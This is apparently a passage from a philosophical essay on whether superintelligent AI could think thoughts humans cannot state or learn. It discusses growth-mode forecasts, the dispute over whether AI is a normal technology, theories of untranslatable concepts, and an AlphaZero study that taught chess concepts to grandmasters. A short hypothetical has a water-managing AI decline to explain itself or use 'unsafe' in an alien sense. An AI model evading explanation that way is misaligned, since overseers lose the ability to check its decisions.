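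No signals reach us from the future, whether or not it contains superintelligence. We predict next week by relying on regularities that we expect to continue, and physicists do the same for the inside of a black hole. The dispute is about whether those regularities will continue after the singularity, and the lack of signals is not evidence either way.

The centre of the black hole matches Vinge's claim better, because general relativity stops working there. But models of human society contain no such breakdown, so the comparison is apt only if we already have another reason to think those models will fail, and then it adds no support for the claim.

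### Past revolutions as growth modes

Past revolutions are more promising evidence because they happened to human societies and left some record. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) uses them to estimate how large the next one might be. It takes estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, from two million BC to the present. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the economist Brad De Long had inferred it from population estimates, assuming that most people lived near subsistence.

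Hanson modelled this history as a sequence of growth modes. Within each mode the economy doubles at regular intervals, and occasionally a faster mode appears and takes over. To combine an old mode x with a new mode y, he used the formula

C(x, y) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

in which a large value of a makes the changeover sharp and a small one makes it gradual. The best fit gave 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour. It gave only 0.094 for the change to industry, which helped farming as well as replacing it. The fitted modes are as follows.

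| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

The speed-up for hunting is relative to the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled roughly every 34 million years. If a new mode outpaced industry by one of these three factors, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson wrote in May 2000 that it seemed hard to avoid concluding that the economy would "likely" see a dramatic change within a century. In the December version, as quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he wrote that it "could" see one. In the abstract of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests"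 such a change.

The weaker wording is right, because three transitions are a tiny sample. There are really only two, since the first transition compares an economy with the size of animal brains, and Hanson admits that these are not directly comparable. The result also depends heavily on the formula. When he added four exponential curves together instead, the sum fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7, but the next doubling time could then be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years.

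Hanson checked both formulas by fitting them to data that stopped at 1900. World product grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. The four added curves gave 35-fold growth, but his preferred formula gave only 22-fold, because it put the dominance of industry at about 2060 instead of 2020. The 2020 date can now be checked too. In Hanson's formula, when two modes contribute equally, the economy grows at the average of their rates. Industry's rate is about 11 per cent a year and farming's is less than a tenth of 1 per cent, so the economy should have been growing at about 5.5 per cent in 2020. In the decade before the pandemic, it grew at between 3 and 4 per cent.

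The data are also poor. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built such a model himself, doubted that elaborate mathematics gives more insight here than verbal debate. Smooth acceleration, an alternative to separate modes, has failed badly as a forecast. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Thorstad reports that the United Nations instead expects population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He concludes that anyone who forecasts sustained acceleration must explain why it would continue, since rapid growth often slows down.

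Hanson suggests that a faster mode of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density. That would explain why new modes appear when they do, but not why each should be more than a hundred times faster than the last. His analogy therefore lacks the link in the source that Bartha requires. It still shows that growth has sped up by a factor of a hundred or more at least once, so nobody can reject another such jump merely because it sounds absurd.

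Past revolutions have a more basic weakness as evidence about whether we could describe such a future, because the people who lived after the farming and industrial revolutions had much the same brains as those who lived before. These cases show that humans can find new concepts for a transformed world, but not what happens when the minds themselves change. Growth figures might not even reflect such a change. Sullivan remarked that human beings could dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist observed only a modest rise in national product.

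### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on a different set of past cases, including electricity and the internet. They count even these as normal technologies, so calling AI normal does not mean that its effects will be small. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, as the comparisons with goldfish and chimpanzees do. Their thesis is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology.

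*AI as Normal Technology* explains why its past cases went as they did, which Hanson does not. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. A large language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is an innovation. Diffusion starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and it continues as people adapt what they do to the new tool. The later stages take time because people and organizations change slowly. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from putting an electric motor where the steam engine had been. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. As the journalist Derek Thompson summarizes this reading of history, investment bubbles, lost jobs and a dangerous early period before regulation are also normal.

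The best-known critics are at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Their reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". They expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that present judgements about what it cannot do will no longer matter. If they are right, AI differs critically from electricity, which never took over the work of electrical engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor also see two separate worldviews. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why a middle ground is hard to find, and says that people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding another.

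The two groups published a joint statement in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), although Kuhn might have expected them to talk past each other. At a two-day workshop that July, participants had looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade.

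They give the kind of reason that an argument from analogy needs. When earlier machines took over a task, workers moved to tasks that machines could not do, and those tasks then limited the pace of change. Strong AGI would by definition be better than people at moving to new tasks, so the human bottleneck that slowed electricity down would disappear. The remaining disagreement is about whether such systems are coming soon. In the statement, the *AI 2027* team gives median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. They think it would take long experience in the real world, which would limit the speed of progress. If it came gradually, their framework might stay useful along the way, but they consider the end of that route too far off to foresee or plan for. So the defenders of the most ordinary comparison also think there is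 a limit to what they can predict, though they attribute it to distance in time rather than to the nature of superhuman minds.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a group of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how a new case will turn out. AI belongs to many such groups, including general-purpose technologies and new kinds of intelligent being, and the estimate depends on which one the forecaster picks.

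Suppose a historian lists twenty general-purpose technologies and finds that two of them, farming and the steam engine, brought a new growth mode. The rule of succession, a simple rule from probability theory, estimates the chance that the next case will do the same as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of cases and s is the number that brought a new growth mode. Here it gives 3/22, or about 14 per cent. If she instead counts AI as a new kind of highly intelligent being, the only earlier case is humankind, which did bring a new growth mode, and the rule gives 2/3, or about 67 per cent. Most of that 67 per cent comes from the rule's starting assumption, because the rule gives 1/2 when there are no cases at all.

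People tend to choose the comparison class they know best. In 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, parodied the singularity debate in the style of the King James Bible. Each man sees the singularity according to his profession, and the economist announces that it will proceed like all other revolutions. Others compare the singularity to past hopes that were disappointed. The novelist David Brin, commenting on Vinge in the same year, placed it in a long line of dreams of transcendence that included Marxism, eugenics and nuclear power too cheap to meter. He said he believed in it anyway because the alternative was too awful to accept, which is a reason to hope for the singularity but not evidence that it will happen.

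The same problem arises within a single data series. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether forecasters should rely on the very long trend of accelerating growth or on the stagnation of recent decades. Open Philanthropy notes that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, and that nobody can be sure whether the present one is different.

A forecaster has no rule for choosing the correct class, but she can ask, as Norton does, why the cases in a class turned out as they did and whether AI shares that cause. Kapoor and colleagues did this when they stopped arguing about whether AI resembles electricity and asked how long people will remain the bottleneck. Evidence can help answer that question. According to the statement in Asterisk, both groups expected that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole, though not dramatically. Measurements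 of the pace of research could test this, but the groups did not specify in the statement how large a speed-up would count as dramatic, so each could cite a moderate one as support for its own view.

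## Whether there could be thoughts that no human language can state

The comparison with chimpanzees left open whether human minds lack some capacity as important as language. If they do, there may be thoughts that no human language can state, even with new words, and human language could not fully describe a world run by minds that have them. Philosophers discussed this possibility well before 1993, mostly by asking how different two sets of concepts can be.

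### A vocabulary that people can learn but not translate

Kuhn's incommensurable vocabularies seem to be evidence that some thoughts cannot be stated in our language. Many eighteenth-century chemists, for example, thought that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. On this theory, a candle under a glass jar goes out when the air in the jar can absorb no more phlogiston. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated a red powder made from mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned unusually brightly. He called the gas "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it was air that had lost its phlogiston and could therefore absorb much more. Antoine Lavoisier called the same gas oxygen and held that burning things absorb it.

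A modern chemist translating Priestley can usually write "oxygen" for "dephlogisticated air". But she has no modern equivalent for "phlogiston", since no single substance leaves everything that burns. "Lack of oxygen" works in some sentences, but in others "phlogiston" seems to refer to hydrogen, which several chemists of the time took to be phlogiston. If she chose a different modern word each time, Priestley would seem to switch topics partway through his arguments, and readers would not see why he thought he was discussing one substance.

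In a 1983 paper, Kuhn stressed that people can learn a vocabulary they cannot translate. A historian of chemistry learns Priestley's words much as a child learns a first language, by seeing how speakers apply them, and ends up bilingual. So humans may be able to learn to state a thought that nobody can state in today's terms. Nobody could say in the English of 1700 that rusting iron takes up oxygen, but a chemist could a century later. Such cases are only limited evidence that humans could learn the vocabulary of another kind of mind, because humans invented every vocabulary in the history of science.

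### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that talk of radically different concepts was confused. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he remarked that Kuhn was brilliant at describing science before a revolution in the language scientists used afterwards. Kuhn could later answer that he had been teaching the old vocabulary, not translating it. But Davidson also argued more generally that nobody can make sense of a wholly untranslatable set of concepts.

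In a quick version of the argument, any evidence that we cannot interpret a creature's noises is equally evidence that the noises are not speech. Davidson accepted the conclusion but not this version, which merely makes translatability part of the definition of language. His full argument has five steps.

1. Two people have different conceptual schemes only if nobody can translate their languages into each other.
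2. Something we cannot translate would still count as a language if it stood in the right relation to the world or to experience, by organizing it or by fitting it.
3. Only a collection of separate things can be organized. Someone can organize the shoes and shirts in a closet, but not the closet itself. A language that organizes things we can tell apart must be very like ours.
4. Sentences that fit all possible evidence are simply true. An alien scheme would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable".
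5. We do not understand what it is for a sentence to be true independently of translating it.

For the fifth step, Davidson relied on the logician Alfred Tarski. A good theory of truth for German must imply, for each German sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The last three words translate the German sentence. We could not complete such a statement for an untranslatable sentence, so Davidson concluded that we would not understand the claim that the sentence is true.

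Davidson then considered languages that we can translate in part. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend, whose eyesight is good, admires the "yawl". You will probably decide that he uses the word differently from you, since that makes his belief reasonable. Davidson argued that all interpretation works like this. We have to assume that a speaker is right about most things before we can work out what she means, so we can recognize a disagreement only if we agree with her about much else. He concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from ours.

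The first step has an important gap. In a parenthesis, Davidson set aside "possible asymmetries", where translation works in only one direction. Translation between humans and a superintelligence would probably be asymmetric in this way, since the superintelligence could translate everything we say, but some of its own thoughts would have no English counterpart. The third step also shows less than it seems to. Davidson allowed that one language may have a word for a class of things that no expression in another language picks out, provided that both languages distinguish the same objects. This is a modest failure of translation, but his argument doesn't limit how important such a word could be.

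The fifth step is the most doubtful. Tarski's condition tests theories of truth that we state in a language we know, and it does not rule out true sentences that we cannot translate. Nobody can read Linear A, a script of Bronze Age Crete, but some of the tablets probably record correctly how much grain was in a storeroom. A defender of Davidson would answer that somebody could translate Linear A with enough evidence. To test the step properly, we need truths that a group of people could never state.

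### Nagel's nine-year-olds

The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave such a case in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). People who permanently have the mind of a nine-year-old, he noted, cannot understand Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, or Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof. Suppose that such people were the only humans who had ever existed. One of them, Realist junior, suspects that there are truths none of them could ever grasp. Davidson junior replies that this suspicion makes no sense, because they have no idea of truth that goes beyond what they can say. We can see that Realist junior is right, because Maxwell's equations hold in their world too. If Davidson junior's reply fails there, it also cannot show that adult humans are able to state every truth.

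A defender of Davidson can point out that the nine-year-olds share most of our beliefs, such as that snow is white, so we could translate nearly everything they say. The example therefore does not show that a wholly untranslatable language is possible. But the claim that a superintelligence would be beyond our understanding does not require such a language. A superintelligence might agree with us that snow is white and also know truths as important as Maxwell's equations that no human could state.

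Davidson's conclusion about what we could judge is harder to dismiss. He imagined a Saturnian who speaks a language we can translate and who translates another language, Plutonian, which we cannot. If the Saturnian told us it was doing this, we would start to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly. That doubt is sensible if we have only the Saturnian's word, but a superintelligence could give us better evidence. If it read another machine's messages, which no human could interpret, and then repeatedly predicted earthquakes to the hour, we would have good reason to think the messages contained truths. The philosopher David Roden denies that humans must be able to interpret posthumans.

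A critic could also object to Nagel's starting point. Real nine-year-olds grow up, and perhaps any mind that can speak and reason as well as a nine-year-old could eventually understand physics, given enough time and help. Several writers have defended similar views.

### The case that human understanding has no limit in kind

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. He proved that one such machine, the universal machine, can imitate any other if its tape carries a description of that machine's rules. A person with a pencil and enough paper and time can do the same.

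Damien Sullivan used this result in the 1998 debate about Vinge. He pictured all truths as a square, and everything that humans have learned as a branching tree inside it. A superhuman mind might find every branch obvious from birth and quickly grow several more layers, but those layers would still be inside the square, where a human with enough time could follow. He thought such a mind would differ from ours as a fast computer with a large memory differs from a slow one with a small memory. Any computer differs in kind from a wristwatch, but he saw no reason to think that a superhuman mind would differ in kind from ours. He called his thesis very vague and admitted that he might never find out if it was wrong.

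Sullivan's argument needs three assumptions: that a superhuman mind thinks by computing, that a human can carry out any computation, and that carrying out the computation behind a thought is enough to understand it. Many but not all philosophers accept the first. The second is true only if the human has far more time than anyone does. Suppose a machine performs 10¹⁵ simple operations in one second of thought. A person doing one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years to finish them.

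The third assumption is probably false. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rulebook in English. By following the rules, he answers written questions in Chinese so well that people outside take him for a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Some critics reply that the whole system of man and rulebook understands Chinese. Even if they are right, this doesn't help Sullivan, because the man himself still doesn't understand Chinese. Similarly, a human who carried out a superintelligence's computations by hand could produce its thoughts without having them.

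Hanson bases his case on general language, which humans have and goldfish lack. He thought that with such language, even rather stupid computer programs can understand almost anything explained to them in enough detail. This is true only if "understand" means no more than storing a description and drawing inferences from it. Hanson added that groups can manage complexity that no single member can. But nobody knows whether a superhuman idea could be divided into parts that one person can understand, as the Boeing 747 discussed in the messages by Finney and colleagues can be.

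In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. If a brain is too slow or too small, he says, technology can add speed and memory. He argues that believing in any further barrier means believing that part of the world has no explanation, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

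This last argument confuses being unable to explain something with its having no explanation. Electromagnetism has an explanation, even though Nagel's nine-year-olds could not give it. Deutsch would presumably deny that such people could exist, on the grounds that anyone who can explain things at all can explain everything that has an explanation. Explanation would then have a threshold, as computation does. But Turing could prove his result because he had defined exactly what his machines do. Nobody has defined explaining as exactly, so Deutsch's claim is still a conjecture.

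### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that there may be properties humans cannot grasp. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. He thought a monkey may grasp properties that a rat cannot, and a human may grasp properties that a monkey cannot, and he saw no reason to expect the series to end with humans.

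McGinn's main example was the property of the brain that gives rise to consciousness. We form concepts of our experiences by introspection, which does not reveal the brain. Perception and the sciences based on it give us concepts of the brain, but they cannot give us concepts of experience. To understand the property, we would need a concept that connects the brain to experience, and McGinn argued that neither introspection nor perception can provide one. He believed the property itself is perfectly natural, and that a different kind of mind might find it easy to understand.

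The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that McGinn's animals differ from us because a monkey cannot even ask what electrons are, whereas we understand the question about consciousness. This is a good objection if people who can ask a question can always understand the answer. A child can ask why the sky is blue long before she can follow the physics, although she can learn it when she is older. McGinn's own evidence is also weak. People failed for thousands of years to explain why children resemble their parents, and then succeeded within about a century.

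Even if McGinn is right, the missing property is expressible in one sense, because we can already refer to it as "the property of the brain that explains consciousness" and could give it a name. But we would not understand how it explains consciousness.

### A proof too long for a lifetime

That gap between stating something and understanding it already exists in mathematics. The 200-terabyte proof of 2016 is about colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Its individual steps are easy. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue, because 3² + 4² = 5². If 12 is also blue, 13 must be red, because 5² + 12² = 13². The proof shows that every attempt to colour the numbers up to 7,825 eventually requires some number to be both colours, although the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured successfully.

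At one character per byte and 25 characters a second, a person would need about 250,000 years to read the proof without a break. More than 6,000 people could divide it among themselves, each reading sixteen hours a day for sixty years. Together they would know that every step is correct, but none of them would know why the colouring first fails at 7,825.

Someone can find the total of the numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them one at a time, or by noticing that they form fifty pairs, 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, each adding up to 101. Both methods give 5,050, but only the second shows her why, and it lets her add the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in her head. People who checked each step of a proof too long to keep in mind would be missing this kind of understanding. A superintelligence might find an idea like the pairing that makes the proof short, and might be able to teach it to us. It is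 also possible that no short proof exists, in which case the superintelligence's only advantage would be its ability to keep the whole long proof in mind.

The universality arguments do not rule out ideas too big for our memories, as Sullivan accepted. In practice, a limit on the size of the ideas we can grasp may matter as much as a limit on their kind. If the reasons for a decision took 250,000 years to read, nobody could use them to decide whether to accept it.

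### Facts that nobody could tell us

Many facts are beyond us only because they are too long to state. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, gives the example of the distance between every pair of grains of sand on Earth. With about 10²⁴ grains, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ distances, and no human could state them all, though anybody could state any one of them. He is interested in a stricter kind of ineffable fact, which we could not represent in thought or language even with unlimited time and memory.

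To identify ineffable facts, Hofweber proposes an incommunicability test, which imagines aliens who know the fact and have also mastered our language. If they could tell us the fact, it was never ineffable. They could tell us about a distant object we have no name for by giving us a name for it. They could also give us a word for an unfamiliar property, such as Hofweber's "wallereanesfsa", and we might then succeed in talking about the property without understanding it. They could even name a whole fact, so that we could say "R is true" without any idea what R is. Hofweber considers that too easy a way of stating something and does not count it.

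Some facts might still be ineffable because our sentences have the wrong structure to state them. In our simplest sentences, we say that a thing has a property, as in "the cat is asleep". To say "the cat is asleep because the room is warm", we also need a word that joins two whole sentences. Since facts of one kind need that extra resource, Hofweber asks why humans should happen to have every resource that any fact requires. A different kind of mind might use a form of sentence that we could not learn.

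He gives several arguments that there are facts no human language can state. A honeybee can represent where nectar is but not that Greece has an economic crisis, and other creatures might likewise represent facts that we cannot. This argument has the same weakness as the comparison with goldfish, since bees have no general language. A better argument is that human minds evolved to deal with medium-sized, fairly stable objects that one can eat or should avoid, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they could represent every fact. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who says they can. Deutsch would reply that the ability to explain, once it arose, applied to far more than the problems that produced it.

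If there are ineffable facts, meaning facts that no human language can state, it is odd that we never run into them. In *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, Hofweber (2018) explains this with a comparison from arithmetic. A creature that could talk only about whole numbers, and could only add, subtract and multiply, would always get another whole number. It would naturally believe that there are no other numbers, even though infinitely many fractions lie between 0 and 1. If it learned to divide, it would find them. Similarly, the facts humans can represent may never lead us to facts we can't represent, because the cause of any event we can describe is something else we can describe. Hofweber calls this the sub-algebra hypothesis and concludes that it calls for humility in metaphysics, which makes claims about the whole of reality, but not in ordinary inquiry.

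Hofweber then questions an assumption behind all these arguments, that facts are things our sentences refer to. On a rival view, which he has defended elsewhere, "she said that it rained" does not relate her to a thing called a fact. "We can state every fact" then sums up a very long list of sentences in our own language, such as "we can state that it rained" and "we can state that snow is white". Every sentence on the list is true, so there are no ineffable facts. On this view, even aliens who could easily conquer the Earth could not represent more facts than we can. He thinks the reasons for this view are good but not conclusive.

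Even if the view is correct, it offers little reassurance. Nagel's nine-year-olds could apparently make the same argument in their language and still be unable to learn electromagnetism. If adult humans were similarly limited compared with a superintelligence, it would hardly matter to them whether philosophers called the things they couldn't learn "facts".

### Languages with a different structure

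The philosopher Matti Eklund makes this idea of missing structure more precise in *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024), where a language is alien relative to another if it has additional kinds of expression, not just additional words. Borges's story "Tlön, Uqbar, Orbis Tertius" describes a language without nouns, in which the equivalent of "the moon rose above the river" would be, in English, "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". But IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* points out that this language still depends on a familiar category, the verb.

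Logic provides a better example. Suppose a language consists of whole sentences, such as "this raven is black", joined by "and", "or" and "not". Its speakers can describe any raven for which they have a sentence, but they cannot say that every raven is black if there is no limit to how many ravens there might be. More words of the kinds they already have would not help, because they need "every", which does a different job from any word in their language. With it, they can state laws of nature as well as lists of observations.

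Eklund (2024) argues in *Alien Structure* that alien languages are possible and that one of them might describe reality best. In a review, Mahant (2025) contrasts the alien with the merely unfamiliar, which people can examine and get used to. This contrast is less sharp in practice, since children easily learn "every", which is alien to the simple language above. Humans might also be able to learn a language whose structure is unlike that of any human language, as they learn musical or mathematical notation. So the possibility of alien languages does not show that any thought is beyond us unless we also have reason to think that we could not learn some of those languages.

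In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever raise a similar question about machines. They ask what makes a computer program's score for a loan applicant mean that the applicant is a bad risk. They favour the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. For example, Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he meant elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell them apart. Similarly, a program's score might be about credit risk because of how people trained and used the program, even if nothing inside it resembles a banker's idea of risk.

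The same approach also allows for AI systems whose states are about things for which humans have no concept, and whose contents depend on different facts from those that determine ours. Cappelen and Dever consider such systems in a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. For example, a program trained to predict loan defaults might respond to a pattern in people's lives that no banker has noticed. People could still name that pattern, just as they could use a word borrowed from Hofweber's aliens, and perhaps learn to recognize it.

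### A superintelligence that explains itself

Suppose a superintelligence that speaks fluent English manages a town's water supply and tells the council to empty the reservoir. The council asks why. If Sullivan and Deutsch are right, there is an explanation that people could follow, though it might take years of study. The answer "you would not understand" could then mean, at best, that there isn't enough time to explain, and the councillors should suspect an excuse. If the difficulty is like the one with phlogiston, they would do better to ask the superintelligence to teach them new terms than to insist on an answer in the vocabulary they already have.

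Davidson's account of interpretation suggests that the councillors would fail to understand only part of the machine's thinking. To understand its English at all, they must already agree with it about water, concrete and people drowning. They could therefore narrow down what they were missing, for instance by establishing that it concerned the dam and not the weather. But if Nagel is right, the machine could be telling the truth when it says that no human could grasp its reason. The councillors couldn't tell from the statement itself whether it was a lie, so they would have to judge it by the machine's record.

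Even if McGinn is right about cases like this one, the machine could still help the councillors. It might name a property, tell them that dams with this property fail within a month, and supply an instrument that detects it. The councillors could test that claim on old dams nobody needs, and then rely on the instrument without knowing how it works.

The reservoir is a harder case for Hofweber's claim that ineffable facts make no difference to ordinary questions. That claim depends on our being able to describe the causes of anything we can describe. We have been able to do so in a world without superintelligences. But if a mind grasped facts that we can't and acted on them, those facts would affect things we can describe, such as our reservoirs. Engineers might still be able to record every electrical state that led to the order, but that record may be as unhelpful as the 200 terabytes of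 coloured numbers.

Finally, an explanation that everyone seemed to understand could mislead them. Davidson imagined a minister who orders people to stop talking about emotions and to talk about brain states instead. The minister can't tell from their new phrases whether their concepts have changed, because the new phrases may express the old concepts. With the water system, the danger is that familiar phrases may express unfamiliar concepts. If Cappelen and Dever are right that a machine's contents may be alien, "the dam is unsafe" could be about something else when the machine uses it. The councillors might discover this only when the machine applied the word "unsafe" to a dam that no engineer would worry about, or failed to apply it to one that was about to burst.

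## Whether people can learn the concepts of existing AI systems

Researchers cannot yet study a superintelligence, but some existing AI systems outperform every human at a single task, and researchers can test whether people can learn the concepts those systems use. Chess suits this test well because programs have been stronger than the best players since the late 1990s, and players have recorded their ideas for centuries, so it is fairly clear what humans already know. Researchers can also count how many puzzles a player solves before and after a lesson.

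### New chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network estimates which side is winning and which moves are promising, and a search procedure uses those estimates to explore how play might continue. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and patterns inside the network.

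Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that humans did not have. For every position, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights, one for each activation, and that the weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly the concept is present.

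To find the weights, they used the lines of play that AlphaZero's search had considered. In a given position, AlphaZero prefers one line and rejects others. If a concept explains the preference, its score should be higher along the preferred line, so they looked for weights v that satisfy

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every move t

where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) on the preferred line and (0.1, 0.3, 0.5) on the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 0.9 and 0.1, so they fit. Many other weights fit too, and the researchers chose those with the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero and leaves out irrelevant information.

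The researchers studied two layers of AlphaZero's network, each with 16,384 activations. In both layers, the activations varied in more independent ways for positions from AlphaZero's games than for positions from grandmasters' games (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer, 6,771 against 6,544 in the other). This was their first sign that AlphaZero's play contained something that human play did not. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they used positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

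The method produced far too many candidate concepts, most of them familiar or useful in only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

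They then tried to rebuild each surviving concept's weights, first from patterns in human games and then from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1 per cent. About 175 of 10,000 candidates would pass both filters. "New" here means missing from a sample of grandmasters' games, so a player might have had the idea without ever using it.

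The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

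| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to move White's bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasteful detour weakened the shelter around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that players normally avoid, and come out better. If Black's pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of the four after it.

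Schut and colleagues could explain each move in ordinary chess terms but admitted that it was not clear what made the puzzles examples of a single concept. They suggested that a truly new concept might need a new word. The grandmasters apparently used examples to learn something nobody had put into words, much as apprentice bakers learn to judge when dough is ready.

### What four grandmasters can show

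Players improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain very unlikely to be due to chance. But if each concept counts as one observation, the published counts give a standard error of at least 0.3. In that case the gain is probably still real, though the evidence is much weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

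It is also uncertain what the players learned. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a grandmaster may just start looking for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but think that players of this strength look for such moves anyway. They compared their machine student with one trained on random positions, but a similar comparison for humans would have helped. If another group of grandmasters had studied random AlphaZero puzzles and improved just as much, that would have meant the players learned AlphaZero's style rather than particular concepts.

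The researchers call their result a proof of concept. If one champion really learned an idea missing from human play, then people can learn at least some of a superhuman machine's concepts. The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers discarded every concept that their machine student failed to learn and chose the people most likely to succeed. The players' failure to improve on some concepts is also weak evidence of a limit. The puzzles for those concepts may have been harder, and the players had little time, whereas chess students normally spend years on ideas that their teachers can explain.

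### The argument for new words

The grandmasters could learn without words because they had a board and a lot of shared experience. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will generally need new words for machine concepts, and that machines will need new words for human ones. The paper assumes that the two sets of concepts differ even where they seem to match. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found that the activity of a single unit in a network tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The unit became known as the "sentiment neuron", which suggests that it responds to what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind researchers that they still have to find out what the unit responds to.

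They also value words for being short and easy to combine. Chess players talk about forks and pins because describing the positions each time would be tedious, and anyone who knows the word "house" can also form "houseboat" and "courthouse". A useful word leaves out most of the detail. People can already record all of a network's calculations, but the full record leaves them almost as puzzled as before.

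One objection is that existing language is enough, since people can describe any new thing in a longer phrase. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but consider such descriptions too cumbersome to use. This is a large concession, because their argument then shows only that people could not conveniently think or talk about a machine concept without a name for it, not that any such concept is inexpressible. In practice, the inconvenience may be nearly as serious as inexpressibility, as with reasons that are too long to read.

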